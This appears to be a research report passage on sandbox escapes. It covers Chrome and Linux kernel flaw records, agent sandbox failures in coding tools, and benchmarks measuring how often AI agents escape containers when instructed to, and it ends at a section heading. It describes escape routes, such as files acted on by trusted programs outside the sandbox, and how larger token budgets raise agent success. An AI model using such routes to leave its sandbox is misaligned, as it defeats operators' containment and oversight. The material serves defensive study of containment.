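Nobody appears to have published a total of Chrome flaws labelled as sandbox escapes for 2024, 2025 or 2026, but Chrome 151 offers a sample. Google rated 78 of the flaws fixed in that release critical or high. ALT Linux reproduces the full records for 53 of them, and 37 of those records, or 70 per cent, describe a possible escape. Twenty-nine of the 37 flaws require a compromised renderer. Some medium-severity flaws also carry the escape label. If the same proportion held for Chrome 149, which had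 more than 100 critical and high-severity flaws, that release fixed at least 70 possible escapes, and the total for 2026 is probably in the hundreds.

It is impossible to tell how much of an increase that is. The 2024 records in Intruder's *Google Chrome vulnerabilities* mostly refer to "heap corruption", which describes damage to a program's memory but not what an attacker could gain from it. Intruder's list uses the same wording for a 2025 flaw in Site Isolation, the feature that keeps different websites in separate processes. By July 2026, the records for many comparable memory errors called them possible escapes. The number of flaws labelled as possible escapes would therefore jump even if the flaws themselves were no different.

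### An escape that lasted 13 years

In early 2026, Google built an agent harness (software that lets a language model use tools to carry out a long task) and used it to have Gemini search Chrome's code for flaws. One of the flaws Gemini found was a sandbox escape that had been in the code for more than 13 years. An attacker who had compromised the renderer could have used it to make the browser read files on the user's machine.

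SecurityWeek identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-3545 and dates the fix to early May. However, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3545* (2026), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows that the record was published on 4 March and that the fix came in an update to Chrome 145. The record gives the flaw a severity score of 9.6.

For most of those 13 years, outside researchers had a financial reason to look for such flaws, and Google's own staff were also searching. They may have missed this one because it was a failure to check some data properly rather than a memory error. Fuzzing, a common automated method that feeds a program many unusual inputs, is best at finding errors that make the program crash, and a missing check may not cause a crash.

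Nobody is known to have used the flaw in an attack. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-3545* (2026) includes an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none". This is weak evidence about the previous 13 years, because an attacker who read a few files and left may not have been noticed. The case shows that a heavily studied sandbox can contain an escape for more than a decade. The high price of escapes meant only that few people could find one and make it work.

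The record for CVE-2026-3545 also omits the requirement that the attacker first compromise the renderer, although Google's own account includes it. The eight possible escapes in the Chrome 151 sample whose records don't list this requirement may therefore be harder to exploit than they appear.

### Flaws that attackers have used

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's threat intelligence group, counts 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025 before a fix was public, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Browsers accounted for less than 10 per cent of the 2025 total, or at most eight flaws, and browser exploitation fell to its lowest recorded level. SecurityWeek notes that 11 of the 90 were in Google products, which include Android as well as Chrome.

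Each of the 2025 browser escapes that Charrier and colleagues analysed targeted a particular operating system or a particular device's hardware, so none would have worked against Chrome's sandbox on every system. CVE-2025-2783, for example, affected Chrome only on Windows. Attackers had already used this flaw, so its public record doesn't contain the word "potentially". Other escapes relied on Android's software or on graphics software for particular phone chips. These cases may be more relevant to AI agents than most Chrome flaws are, because an agent's sandbox on a laptop also depends on the operating system and hardware beneath it.

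Attackers exploited at least seven Chrome zero-days in 2026. *Google's Chrome Update Patches Sixth Zero-Day Exploited in 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reported the sixth on 4 September, and *Google Patches Exploited Chrome Zero-Day* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reported another on 10 November. Not all were sandbox escapes. CVE-2026-11645, which Google fixed in June, only let an attacker run code inside the sandbox. The count has not risen since 2025 to match the surge in fixes.

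These counts leave out flaws that attackers exploit after a fix exists. Chrome's code is public, so attackers can learn of a flaw from its fix before users receive the update. Google acknowledges that fixes typically take weeks to get from the main code to the version most people use, although it speeds up serious ones. Users then have to restart the browser. To shorten the delay, Google is testing two security updates a week. As Google fixes more flaws, more known flaws remain on machines that haven't been updated.

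VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, covers software of every kind. By 13 November 2026, it had counted 100,222 flaws recorded that year, of which about 1.4 per cent had been exploited (KIberblick, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. In July, VulnCheck put the exploited share of flaws discovered with AI at about 1 per cent (Poireault, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, 2026).

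VulnCheck describes the 1.4 per cent share as stable, but if the share stayed the same while the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws also doubled, from roughly 670 to 1,400. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, warns against dividing one count by the other. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so the number of records can grow without any change in the software or in what attackers do. The 1.4 per cent figure is also not the chance that a given sandbox will fail, because attackers choose which flaws to work on, and many of the unexploited ones are probably in software that few attackers care about.

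### Whether the flaws are running out

The surge could mean that Chrome's sandbox was much weaker than people thought and that AI has exposed this. It could also mean that Chrome's code contains a limited number of flaws and that Google is eliminating them. Google prefers the second interpretation and writes that "Every bug found and fixed is one less foothold for an attacker". Both could be true, since a sandbox that was weak in 2025 could be much stronger by 2027. How reliable the sandbox is depends on how many exploitable flaws remain and how quickly programmers add new ones.

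In a simple model, the number of flaws in a browser depends on both how many programmers add and what fraction searchers find. If programmers add *n* flaws a month and searchers find a fraction *f* of all those present, the stock will settle at *n*/*f*, where the number found each month equals the number added. For example, if programmers add 40 a month and searchers find half of those present, each month will begin with 80 flaws. Better searching would reduce the stock, but it would never eliminate it unless programmers stopped adding flaws.

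The table lists the number of fixes Google announced with selected Chrome releases in 2026. At first glance, the figures seem to show a shrinking stock of vulnerabilities. The figure of 247 for Chrome 155 comes from *Chrome 155 Update Patches 247 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026), and the figures for the next three releases come from separate Google advisories, all titled *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026).

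| Release | Date | Fixes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome 148 | 5 May | 127 | Security Boulevard |
| Chrome 149 | Early June | 429 | SecurityWeek |
| Chrome 150 | 30 June | 433 | Google |
| Chrome 151 | Late July | 370 | Google |
| Chrome 152 | Late summer | 327 | Google |
| Chrome 155 | Early October | 247 | Arghire |
| Chrome 156 | 20 October | 353 | Google |
| Chrome 157 | 3 November | 213 | Google |
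| Chrome 158 | 17 November | 204 | Google |

Google fixed Chrome flaws no more slowly in mid-November than at the end of June, although the number of fixes per release fell by about half. It had moved from a milestone about every four weeks to one every two. It also issued smaller updates in between, including one with 52 fixes in late October (Arghire, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, 2026) and one with 83 on 11 November (Windows Forum, *Chrome 157 Security Update Fixes 83 Flaws*, 2026). Counting these, Google fixed at least 552 flaws in the four weeks after Chrome 156 came out, or about 138 a week. The 1,072 fixes in Chrome 149 and 150 covered about eight weeks, or 134 a week.

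Serious flaws were still turning up too. The update that Arntz reported in December fixed 21 critical flaws, almost as many as Chrome 149 did. A week earlier, Google had fixed a critical sandbox escape, CVE-2026-134401, according to Windows Forum's *Chrome Critical Update Fixes CVE-2026-134401 Sandbox Escape* (2026).

More people were searching for flaws, so a steady number of fixes doesn't show that the number of undiscovered flaws is steady. Google itself found 19 of the 22 critical flaws in Chrome 149, but outsiders reported 14 of the 19 across Chrome 156, 157 and 158. Xinyang Ge of Anthropic reported ten of those 14, and the advisories credit the company's Claude model with helping on four. If many more people are finding only as many flaws as before, flaws may be getting harder to find. But the outsiders found critical flaws in code that Google's own models had been scanning for months.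 The advisories don't show whether Google's scans had missed these flaws or programmers had only just added them.

The age of the flaws Google fixes would help show whether the old stock is running out. If it is, a growing share of them should be in recently written code, and the total should fall towards the rate at which programmers add new ones. If flaws as old as CVE-2026-3545 keep appearing at the same rate, many probably remain. Google could publish these ages, since its automated system for sorting bug reports already records when each flaw entered the code.

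In May, Google's automated checks on new code stopped just over 20 flaws from reaching users. Over the next two months, Google fixed about 536 flaws a month in Chrome. If all of those had come from new code, the checks would have missed about 96 per cent of new flaws. The checks may be that poor, and one month of data is little to go on, but it seems more likely that most of the fixed flaws were old. This supports the view that Google is working through a backlog, though it doesn't show how large the backlog is.

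Knowing how many flaws a search finds for a given amount of effort would also help. Google runs its models over the same code repeatedly and could publish how quickly the number of new finds drops. A drop would show only that one model had found most of the flaws it could find. A better model might still find hundreds more in the same code.

Duplicate reports might be the most useful evidence of how many flaws the code contains. If two teams search independently, the total is roughly the product of their two counts divided by the number of flaws both found. If each finds 100 and they share 50, the code contains about 200 flaws. If they share only 5, it contains about 2,000. Google's system filters out duplicates, so they never appear in the public counts. Even with that data, the estimate could be too low, because teams using similar AI models would tend to find the same flaws.

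Programmers could also add fewer flaws in future. Arghire (2026), in *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes*, counts 163 memory corruption flaws and 125 use-after-free flaws in Chrome 156, together 82 per cent of the total. Google is writing more of Chrome in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors, and adding protections to the older code. If this works, the number of new flaws could fall sharply. These measures would not have prevented CVE-2026-3545, which was a different kind of mistake.

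### What the counts leave out

Changes in labelling affect counts of each type of flaw as well as the count of escapes. Between Chrome 151 and 152, Google renamed many of its categories. For example, "improper input validation" replaced "insufficient validation of untrusted input". None of the 78 critical and high-severity flaws in Chrome 151 was labelled "memory corruption", but 163 of the 353 flaws in Chrome 156 were. A chart of flaws by type would show a sudden rise in memory corruption that is at least partly due to the renaming.

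The date of a fix also may not show when the flaw was found. Chrome 151 and 152 each fixed an autofill flaw reported in 2021. Flaws that Google catches before release are missing from the record, since it promises to disclose only those that reach the stable version.

The most important omission from the record is flaws that people keep secret. Charrier and colleagues believe that browser defences have improved, but also that attackers have become better at hiding, so some of the fall in recorded browser attacks may be a fall in detection. VPNCentral's *Google tracked 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, with enterprise targets rising fast* notes that Google's count for 2024 has risen from 75 to 78 because older attacks came to light later. Flaws that brokers and companies such as Trenchant hold stay out of the record. Some of the thousands that Google fixed in 2026 may have been among them, but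 the sellers and buyers who would know have little reason to tell anyone.

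## The public record of container and virtual machine escapes

No organisation lists escapes from containers and virtual machines in one place, the way Google does for Chrome's fixes. Anyone counting them has to check the advisories of every project and company whose code is part of the sandbox. These escapes matter more for AI agents than browser escapes do, because agents usually run in containers or virtual machines. The record changed abruptly in 2026, when researchers published six flaws in the Linux kernel that could let a program in a virtual machine reach the host.

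### Six flaws beneath virtual machines

Four of the six were in KVM, Linux's own hypervisor. KVM runs inside the host's kernel, so an escape through it can give an attacker control of the whole host. Most published virtual machine escapes give an attacker less, according to *When the bug is real but the path isn't* (Nanos, 2026), because they only take over the program that imitates disks and network cards. VirtFusion's advisory for hosting companies, *ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)*, warns that a customer who controls the host's kernel can reach every other virtual machine on that host.

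Kim (2026) disclosed the first of these KVM escapes in June, in *ITScape*. It affected only ARM processors, and Kim knew of no earlier public exploit for a KVM escape on ARM. The flaw entered the code in April 2024, and kernel developers fixed it on 5 June 2026. Nanos reproduced the escape on a test board with one of the kernel's standard defences switched off, so the result doesn't show how reliable the exploit would be on a production server.

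The Januscape flaw, which Kim disclosed on 6 July, was almost 16 years old when it was fixed. Security Affairs' *Januscape* dates the flaw to August 2010 and the fix to 16 June 2026. It affected Intel and AMD machines that allowed nested virtualization, which means running one virtual machine inside another. Google paid $250,000 for it, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). Kim's public exploit only crashes the host. Fame Systems, a German IT company, reports that Kim held back the version that escapes completely. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known attacks using the flaw as of July.

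The other two KVM flaws have attracted less attention. Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) describes one of them, CVE-2026-46113, as closely related to Januscape. The other is Zapscape, whose public demonstration created a file on the host with full administrative rights, according to GajShield's *New Zapscape KVM Flaw Could Let Privileged L1 Guest Code Escape*. All three flaws are in the part of KVM that manages memory on Intel and AMD processors, so finding one may have led researchers to the others.

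Tencent's security researchers found a flaw they named Vghost in vhost, the part of the Linux kernel that speeds up data transfer into and out of virtual machines and containers. The flaw gave an ordinary user full control of the machine on the five Linux distributions they tested, although on Ubuntu the user had to belong to a particular group. In one specific set-up, a virtual machine could also take over the host program that runs it. The Hacker News' *AI-Found Linux Kernel Flaw Gives Local Users Root* (2026) puts the flaw's age at about nine years. However, it attributes the flaw to the combination of two changes, one in 2017 and one in 2020, each reasonable alone, so the flaw may be closer to six years old.

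PwnEscape, disclosed in October, is the only one of the six that a researcher demonstrated on a company's live service. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai read host memory from inside Vercel Sandbox, a cloud product that runs each customer's code in its own Firecracker microVM. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Yibelo also took control of a host, but only in a laboratory copy of Vercel's set-up. Vercel confirmed the memory leak and said that no report had shown anyone reading a customer's files or secrets. pwn.ai found no misconfiguration in Vercel's sandbox.

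A yearly count of disclosures shows how often researchers find and publish escapes, and it could stay low for years while every host is vulnerable. From August 2010 to June 2026, Linux hosts that allowed nested virtualization on Intel and AMD processors always had at least one undiscovered escape flaw. From April 2024 to June 2026, the kernel contained at least three of the six flaws at once.

### A table of escapes since 2024

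The table covers January 2024 to early December 2026. The rows for 2024 and 2025 come mainly from advisories by runc's maintainers, Docker, NVIDIA and Broadcom, which owns VMware. The 2026 rows come from news sites, researchers and technology companies. One of these sources, *QEMU and UTM Escape* (Ryan A., 2026), presents an escape from QEMU, a widely used program that runs virtual machines and imitates their devices. The escape followed work by Calif's researchers, who paired AI models with human experts. Another, *Not affected by Copy Fail*, by E2B, a company that sells sandboxes for AI agents, describes a kernel flaw that exposed sandboxes built on containers.

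The list leaves out side channels and the many flaws that vendors describe only as possible routes to the host. It is incomplete, so the counts are minimums. "Not mentioned" means attacks may have happened, but the source doesn't mention any.

| Flaw | Layer | Age when fixed | Fixed | Use in attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-21626 | Container: runc | About 3 years | January 2024 | Not mentioned | runc |
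| CVE-2024-0132 | Container: NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Not published | September 2024 | Not mentioned | NVIDIA |
| CVE-2025-23359 | Container: NVIDIA Container Toolkit | About 5 months (incomplete earlier fix) | February 2025 | Not mentioned | NVIDIA |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Container: NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Not published | July 2025 | Not mentioned | NVIDIA |
| CVE-2025-9074 | Container: Docker Desktop | Not published | August 2025 | Not mentioned | Docker |
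| Three flaws disclosed together | Container: runc | Up to about 10 years | November 2025 | Not mentioned | runc |
| CVE-2024-1086 | Kernel shared by containers | About 10 years | January 2024 | Yes | CISA |
| Copy Fail | Kernel shared by containers | Not given | By May 2026 | Not mentioned | E2B |
| Dirty Frag | Kernel shared by containers | Not given | Published May 2026 | Not mentioned | Security Affairs |
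| ITScape | Host kernel: KVM | About 2 years | 5 June 2026 | Not mentioned | Nanos |
| Januscape | Host kernel: KVM | Almost 16 years | 16 June 2026 | None known | Security Affairs |
| CVE-2026-46113 | Host kernel: KVM | Not given | By July 2026 | Not mentioned | Cozystack |
| Zapscape | Host kernel: KVM | Not given | 2026 | Not mentioned | GajShield |
| Vghost | Host kernel: vhost | 6 to 9 years | 3 August 2026 | None known | The Hacker News |
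| PwnEscape | Host kernel: networking | Not given | By October 2026 (partial) | None known | The Hacker News |
| QEMU escape | Device software: QEMU | Not given | Published 28 April 2026 | Not mentioned | Ryan A. |
| VMSA-2024-0006 | VMware | Not published | March 2024 | Not mentioned | Broadcom |
| VMSA-2024-0010 | VMware | Not published | May 2024 | Not mentioned | Broadcom |
| VMSA-2025-0004 | VMware | Not published | March 2025 | Yes | Broadcom |
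| VMSA-2025-0013 | VMware | Not published | July 2025 | Not mentioned | Broadcom |

Only two rows record attacks. Attackers exploited one set of VMware flaws before Broadcom fixed them in March 2025, and CISA lists a 2024 kernel flaw as exploited. Broadcom's other three advisories credit contestants at hacking contests, so VMware's count depends partly on which products the organisers choose as targets. VMware's ESXi was a target again in May 2026, on the last day of the Berlin contest that Childs reported.

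Dividing each count by the 2.93 years covered gives a rough yearly rate. The ranges below are 95 per cent intervals, which assume that disclosures arrive independently and at a constant rate. Flaws disclosed together count as one disclosure.

| Layer | Disclosures | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container software (runc, Docker, NVIDIA) | 6 | 2.0 | 0.8 to 4.5 |
| Host kernel beneath virtual machines | 6 | 2.0 | 0.8 to 4.5 |
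| VMware | 4 | 1.4 | 0.4 to 3.5 |
| QEMU | 1 | 0.3 | Under 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Firecracker's own code | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1.3 |
| gVisor | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1.3 |

The ranges account only for chance, and the true figures would be higher if disclosures are missing. The container rate in particular is probably too low, because the table has no entry for container software in 2026, although a contestant at the Berlin contest exploited the NVIDIA toolkit again that May. The three shared-kernel flaws can't be used to estimate a rate because they are only the best known of many. They were general flaws that gave an attacker full control of a machine, and a program in a container could have used them only if that container's settings allowed it.

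Host kernel disclosures rose sharply in 2026, a change the average doesn't show. All six came that year, equivalent to 6.5 a year, with a range of 2.4 to 14. If the rate had been constant since January 2024, the chance of all six falling in 2026 would have been about one in 1,000. Counting the three related memory flaws as one discovery raises that chance to about one in 100, which still makes a constant rate unlikely.

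New search methods are a plausible cause of the rise, because the flaws were mostly old. Yibelo used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the main reasoning engine, with people directing the work and checking the results. Tencent found Vghost with Corvus AI, a multi-agent system it built to look for kernel flaws, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026). If AI tools caused the rise, the 2026 rate is a better forecast for 2027 than the three-year average, at least until the old flaws run out.

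### The patch gap

Most operators get Linux from a distribution, such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, rather than directly from the kernel's developers. The distribution's maintainers package one version of the kernel and add fixes to it. Kernel developers first add a fix to the main ("upstream") code, then to the older versions they still support. Each distribution then has to release the fix, and each operator has to install it and restart the host. Restarting interrupts all the host's virtual machines unless the operator can move them elsewhere, so operators have a reason to delay it.

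Januscape shows how long a fix can take to reach users. The fix entered the main code on 16 June and the supported older versions on 4 July. Two days later, Kim published the flaw and the exploit. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) warned that every current version of Talos Linux, a distribution for running clusters of containers, was vulnerable. That day, its users could protect themselves only by switching off nested virtualization. A fixed release came later.

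Larger distributions were slow too. On 11 July, 25 days after the upstream fix, *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) announced temporary protections for Ubuntu and stated that the flaw affected all Ubuntu releases. Fame Systems reported that month that many versions of Debian, Ubuntu, SUSE and Red Hat still lacked the fix, and suggested that others might use AI to build the full exploit that Kim had withheld. An operator who installed every update on the day it came out could still have been exposed for weeks.

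Operators sometimes have no reason to hurry because a fix isn't labelled as a security fix. Tencent released the Vghost fix on 3 August. Its title, preserved in MITRE's *CVE-2026-74580* (2026), describes a change to how the kernel resets a cache and doesn't mention security. The CVE record appeared 18 days later, on 21 August. That day, Tencent listed the flaw as a way for a local user to gain privileges. It published its full account, including the virtual machine escape, on 12 October. An operator who read only the August notice might reasonably have thought the flaw didn't matter to virtual machines.

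Delaying the explanation gives operators time to update before attackers learn the details. But as with Chrome, attackers can study the fix, and AI tools that can find a flaw without a hint should be able to work one out more easily from its fix. Quiet fixes could therefore become less useful as a defence, while operators who rely on labels would still update just as slowly.

antiTree's *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (2026) describes a "quiet patch" to Firecracker's jailer, the component that sets up restrictions around each microVM. The flaw it fixed affected only ARM machines and wasn't a complete escape from a microVM, so the table leaves it out.

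An ordinary update can also add a weakness without notice. According to Nanos, Firecracker 1.13.0 exposed the kernel component that contained the ITScape flaw, which versions up to 1.12.1 had not done, and its changelog didn't mention this. An operator who kept Firecracker up to date on ARM machines would have become more exposed to the flaw until the kernel fix arrived.

A released fix does not always fully resolve a vulnerability. The upstream change for PwnEscape is deliberately partial, and the developer who wrote it called it "a defence in depth measure". A week after the disclosure, Blanco (2026) reported in *PwnEscape* that some distributions had released a patch.

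### When discovery outruns repair

These delays all begin after somebody has written a fix. Anthropic's public ledger gives some idea of how long writing one can take. In April 2026, the company launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and records the results in the ledger.

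VulnCheck's critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is based on the ledger, which contained 37,966 findings in early November. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed, and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic had sent another 4,866 to maintainers. Between September and November, the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

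Of the 5,083 findings that were either fixed or reported to maintainers, 217 (4.3 per cent) were marked as fixed. Dividing 217 by all 37,966 findings gives a repair rate of 0.6 per cent, which is misleading because maintainers can't fix what nobody has reported to them. Most of the unreported findings were still waiting for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) stated in October that the company's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and identified human review as the bottleneck.

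Even 4.3 per cent may be too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's review with Anthropic's data and concluded that part of the criticism rests on a misreading. The ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. VulnCheck also counted 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Makers often publish a record when they release a fix, so some of the difference may be fixes missing from the ledger.

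Some reports may also need no fix. The maintainers of curl decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service weren't vulnerabilities. VulnCheck found 1,654 duplicates in the ledger and 419 withdrawn findings.

The ledger covers open-source software in general, so it doesn't show how quickly developers repair sandboxes. Kernel developers fixed ITScape and Januscape before Kim disclosed them, and the important delay was later, in the distributions. Slow repair is more of a danger in the smaller programs around a sandbox, such as the package server through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet. A single volunteer may maintain such a program, and an agent that finds a flaw in it can exploit it without waiting for anyone to review the finding.

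### Failures outside the core boundary

Three days before The Hacker News reported PwnEscape, the security start-up AIR published a different flaw in Vercel Sandbox. The product has a network filter that lets customers restrict an agent to approved destinations. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that AIR found an agent could get data past the filter to an unapproved server. The microVM itself didn't fail. AIR had no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw but couldn't rule it out, and believed the flaw had existed for a long time.

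Vercel had no fix when AIR published, and AIR's co-founder said Vercel needed time because it was still unclear how to repair the filter. The kernel flaw was more serious but in one respect easier to deal with, because its fix could go into Linux and reach every provider. A filter that one company built depends on that company for repairs and on outsiders choosing to examine it.

Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, describe a similar problem on developers' own computers. Their company, Pillar Security, found seven ways out of the sandboxes in four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on it, so the agent didn't have to break the sandbox itself. Other findings involved rules that blocked too little,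 commands that the product wrongly treated as safe, and background services with more power than the agent.

Pillar lists five of the seven findings as fixed. Google considered the two in Antigravity hard to exploit because a developer would first have to trust a project containing hidden malicious instructions. It therefore downgraded them, and The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that it didn't patch them. That requirement makes an attack by an outsider less likely, but it is less reassuring if the agent itself is the threat, because such an agent wouldn't need instructions from anyone.

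Pillar sells a product that monitors this kind of handover between an agent and the programs around it, so it has an interest in making the problem seem large. Even so, the findings suggest that these newer sandboxes fail more often than the established layers. One of the seven findings affected three products and the others affected one each, for a total of nine product failures. If Pillar's "several months" of work means six, that is about 4.5 failures per product per year. The table lists six container disclosures across three products over almost three years, or about 0.7 per product per year. The comparison is crude because one team was deliberately attacking new products, but the gap is wide.

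Official records would understate the number of escapes. Pillar's list gives a CVE number for only one of the seven findings, and two more were awaiting one. A search by CVE number in July would have missed most of the seven.

### Stronger isolation or less scrutiny

The table has no escapes through flaws in gVisor or in Firecracker's own code. The record is so short that the true rate could still be about one a year, but there are good reasons to expect a low rate. Google wrote gVisor in Go and Amazon wrote Firecracker in Rust, and both languages prevent most of the memory errors that account for many escapes. Firecracker also has far less device code than QEMU or VMware. E2B, which uses microVMs, says the separate, reduced kernel inside each one protected it from Copy Fail. E2B is describing its own product, but its account fits the known weakness of a shared kernel.

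KVM's history is a reason not to trust a clean public record. The table has no KVM entries for 2024 or 2025, although Google had been offering a bounty for escapes since 2024 and the Januscape flaw was present the whole time. Someone comparing public records at the end of 2025 could have concluded that KVM was much safer than VMware, which had four advisories by then. In 2026, a few people using new methods found four KVM flaws within months.

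A test with a known amount of effort is better evidence of a sandbox's strength than a lack of reported escapes. In August 2026, Vercel offered up to $1 million in a public challenge to break its Firecracker sandbox, and paid only for demonstrated failures. The challenge produced PwnEscape, which went through the host's networking code instead of through Firecracker. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that in a September test, Firecracker contained AI agents better than traditional virtual machines did, though not perfectly. Both results suggest that Firecracker's own code is strong. gVisor has had less public testing of this kind, although nothing escaped it in the small experiment that Help Net Security published.

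But the operator of a microVM needs the whole host to be secure, and Firecracker depends on KVM and the rest of the host's kernel. Of the six kernel flaws, Januscape and Zapscape require nested virtualization, which the operator can switch off, and the escape through Vghost requires QEMU. That leaves PwnEscape, ITScape on ARM machines, and possibly CVE-2026-46113. Two or three relevant flaws in 11 months is a much worse record than the zero in the table, and a sandbox maker can't improve it much by writing better code.

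## Controlled tests of AI agents against sandboxes

People steered most of the AI tools that found the flaws described so far, but a controlled test removes much of that help. Researchers put an agent in a sandbox, tell it to get out, and record whether it succeeds and what it spends. Results from the tests published in 2026 ranged from escapes in under a minute to no escapes. Much of the difference came from the state of the sandbox and how long the researchers let the agent work.

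### Planted weaknesses in containers

The largest test is SandboxEscapeBench, by Marchand and colleagues of Oxford University and UK AISI. In each of its 18 tasks, an agent gets a command line inside a container and must try to read a file on the host. The host is a virtual machine, which AISI describes as hardened, so an agent that leaves the container still can't reach the researchers' own systems. The researchers tell the agent that it is in a container and must escape, but not which weakness they have planted. The agent has network access but no search tool, and nobody is watching for an intruder.

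Eight of the tasks contain a misconfiguration. The other ten contain a known flaw, the oldest from 2016 and the newest from 2024. A security expert graded each task from 1 to 5 by how long it would take a professional experienced in container escapes. Two more experts graded the tasks independently, and no two of the three differed by more than two levels on any task. The estimated time is under ten minutes for a level 1 task and one to two hours for a level 5 task, far less than the three months that Calif's team spent on Chrome.

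In the first round, nine models tried each task five times, using up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best, escaping in about half of their runs. Each escaped in 40 per cent of runs at level 3 (95 per cent interval 26 to 56 per cent) and in none at levels 4 and 5. To reach about half overall, both must have escaped in almost every run at levels 1 and 2, which contain only misconfigurations. Smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 escaping in 18 per cent of its runs and GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, in 16 per cent.

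These results were out of date within two months. The researchers tested newer models, this time with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five tries. The table shows the results for four of the newer models, with 90 runs each.

| Model | Escapes | Failures | Failures in which the sandbox stopped responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 76 | 14 | 14 |
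| GPT-5.4 Pro | 60 | 30 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 32 | 15 |

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Better models may not explain the whole improvement over those months, because the newer models had 40 times the budget. The starting point is also slightly uncertain, because Marchand and colleagues give Opus 4.5's success rate as 49 per cent in one place and 56 per cent in another. Leaving out the 13 of its 90 runs that were interrupted by errors would roughly account for the difference.

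The chance that an agent will escape from a sound sandbox depends on how likely the sandbox is to have a usable weakness and how likely the agent is to find and exploit it. SandboxEscapeBench measures only the second, because every container in it has a weakness. None of these figures is therefore the overall chance of escape. The benchmark uses a fixed set of known flaws to allow comparison between models. But a model may have read about all ten flaws in training, and an operator who installs updates would have removed them years ago.

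The unintended escapes during development fit the same pattern. Two relied on default login details that the researchers had left in place, and two on known kernel flaws that they had not planted. The models found weaknesses that the researchers had overlooked, but none that were previously unknown. That is still worrying for operators, who also overlook weaknesses. Marchand and colleagues conclude that developers should treat ordinary Docker containers as insufficient by default.

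### What a larger budget buys

In the first round, each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Many runs cost about a dollar, and most attackers could afford ten times that, so money is a weak barrier, at least for known weaknesses.

This smooth curve is an average over very different tasks. On some, nearly all the successful runs used a similar number of tokens, as if the agent had to do a certain amount of work before it could succeed, so one long attempt makes more sense. On others, success came anywhere from early to late in the run, so several shorter attempts may work better. This pattern also makes failures hard to interpret, because an agent that fails on every attempt at 100,000 tokens may succeed regularly at a million. A sandbox that holds when the agent has a small token budget may therefore fail when the budget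 is larger.

Marchand and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which they told the model what the weakness was. Below 100,000 tokens, the hint helped GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a great deal, which suggests that finding the weakness was the main obstacle early on. With larger token budgets, the hint still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. The researchers suspect that GPT-5 learned useful things about its surroundings when it had to explore them without the hint.

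Larger budgets help agents in other kinds of hacking too. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of software for isolating AI-written code, cites work by Folkerts and colleagues at AISI on simulated attacks against a company's network. Success also rose with the logarithm of the token budget and did not level off up to 100 million tokens. The best run completed 22 of the attack's 32 steps. The same comparison cites Wei and colleagues, who improved a hacking agent's score on a set of practice challenges by more than 40 per cent, relative to its starting score, for at most $36 of computing. A test of a standard agent may therefore underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the same model.

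A budget of 100 million tokens is large but not prohibitive. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens for its newest models. At that price, reading 100 million tokens would cost $800, before any discount for text the model has already processed. Output tokens cost five times as much, but an agent usually reads far more than it writes. Google's top bounty for a Chrome escape would pay for about 300 such runs. Those runs wouldn't necessarily produce a Chrome escape, because the benchmark's planted flaws are far easier to find than real flaws in Chrome.

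### Runs that broke the sandbox

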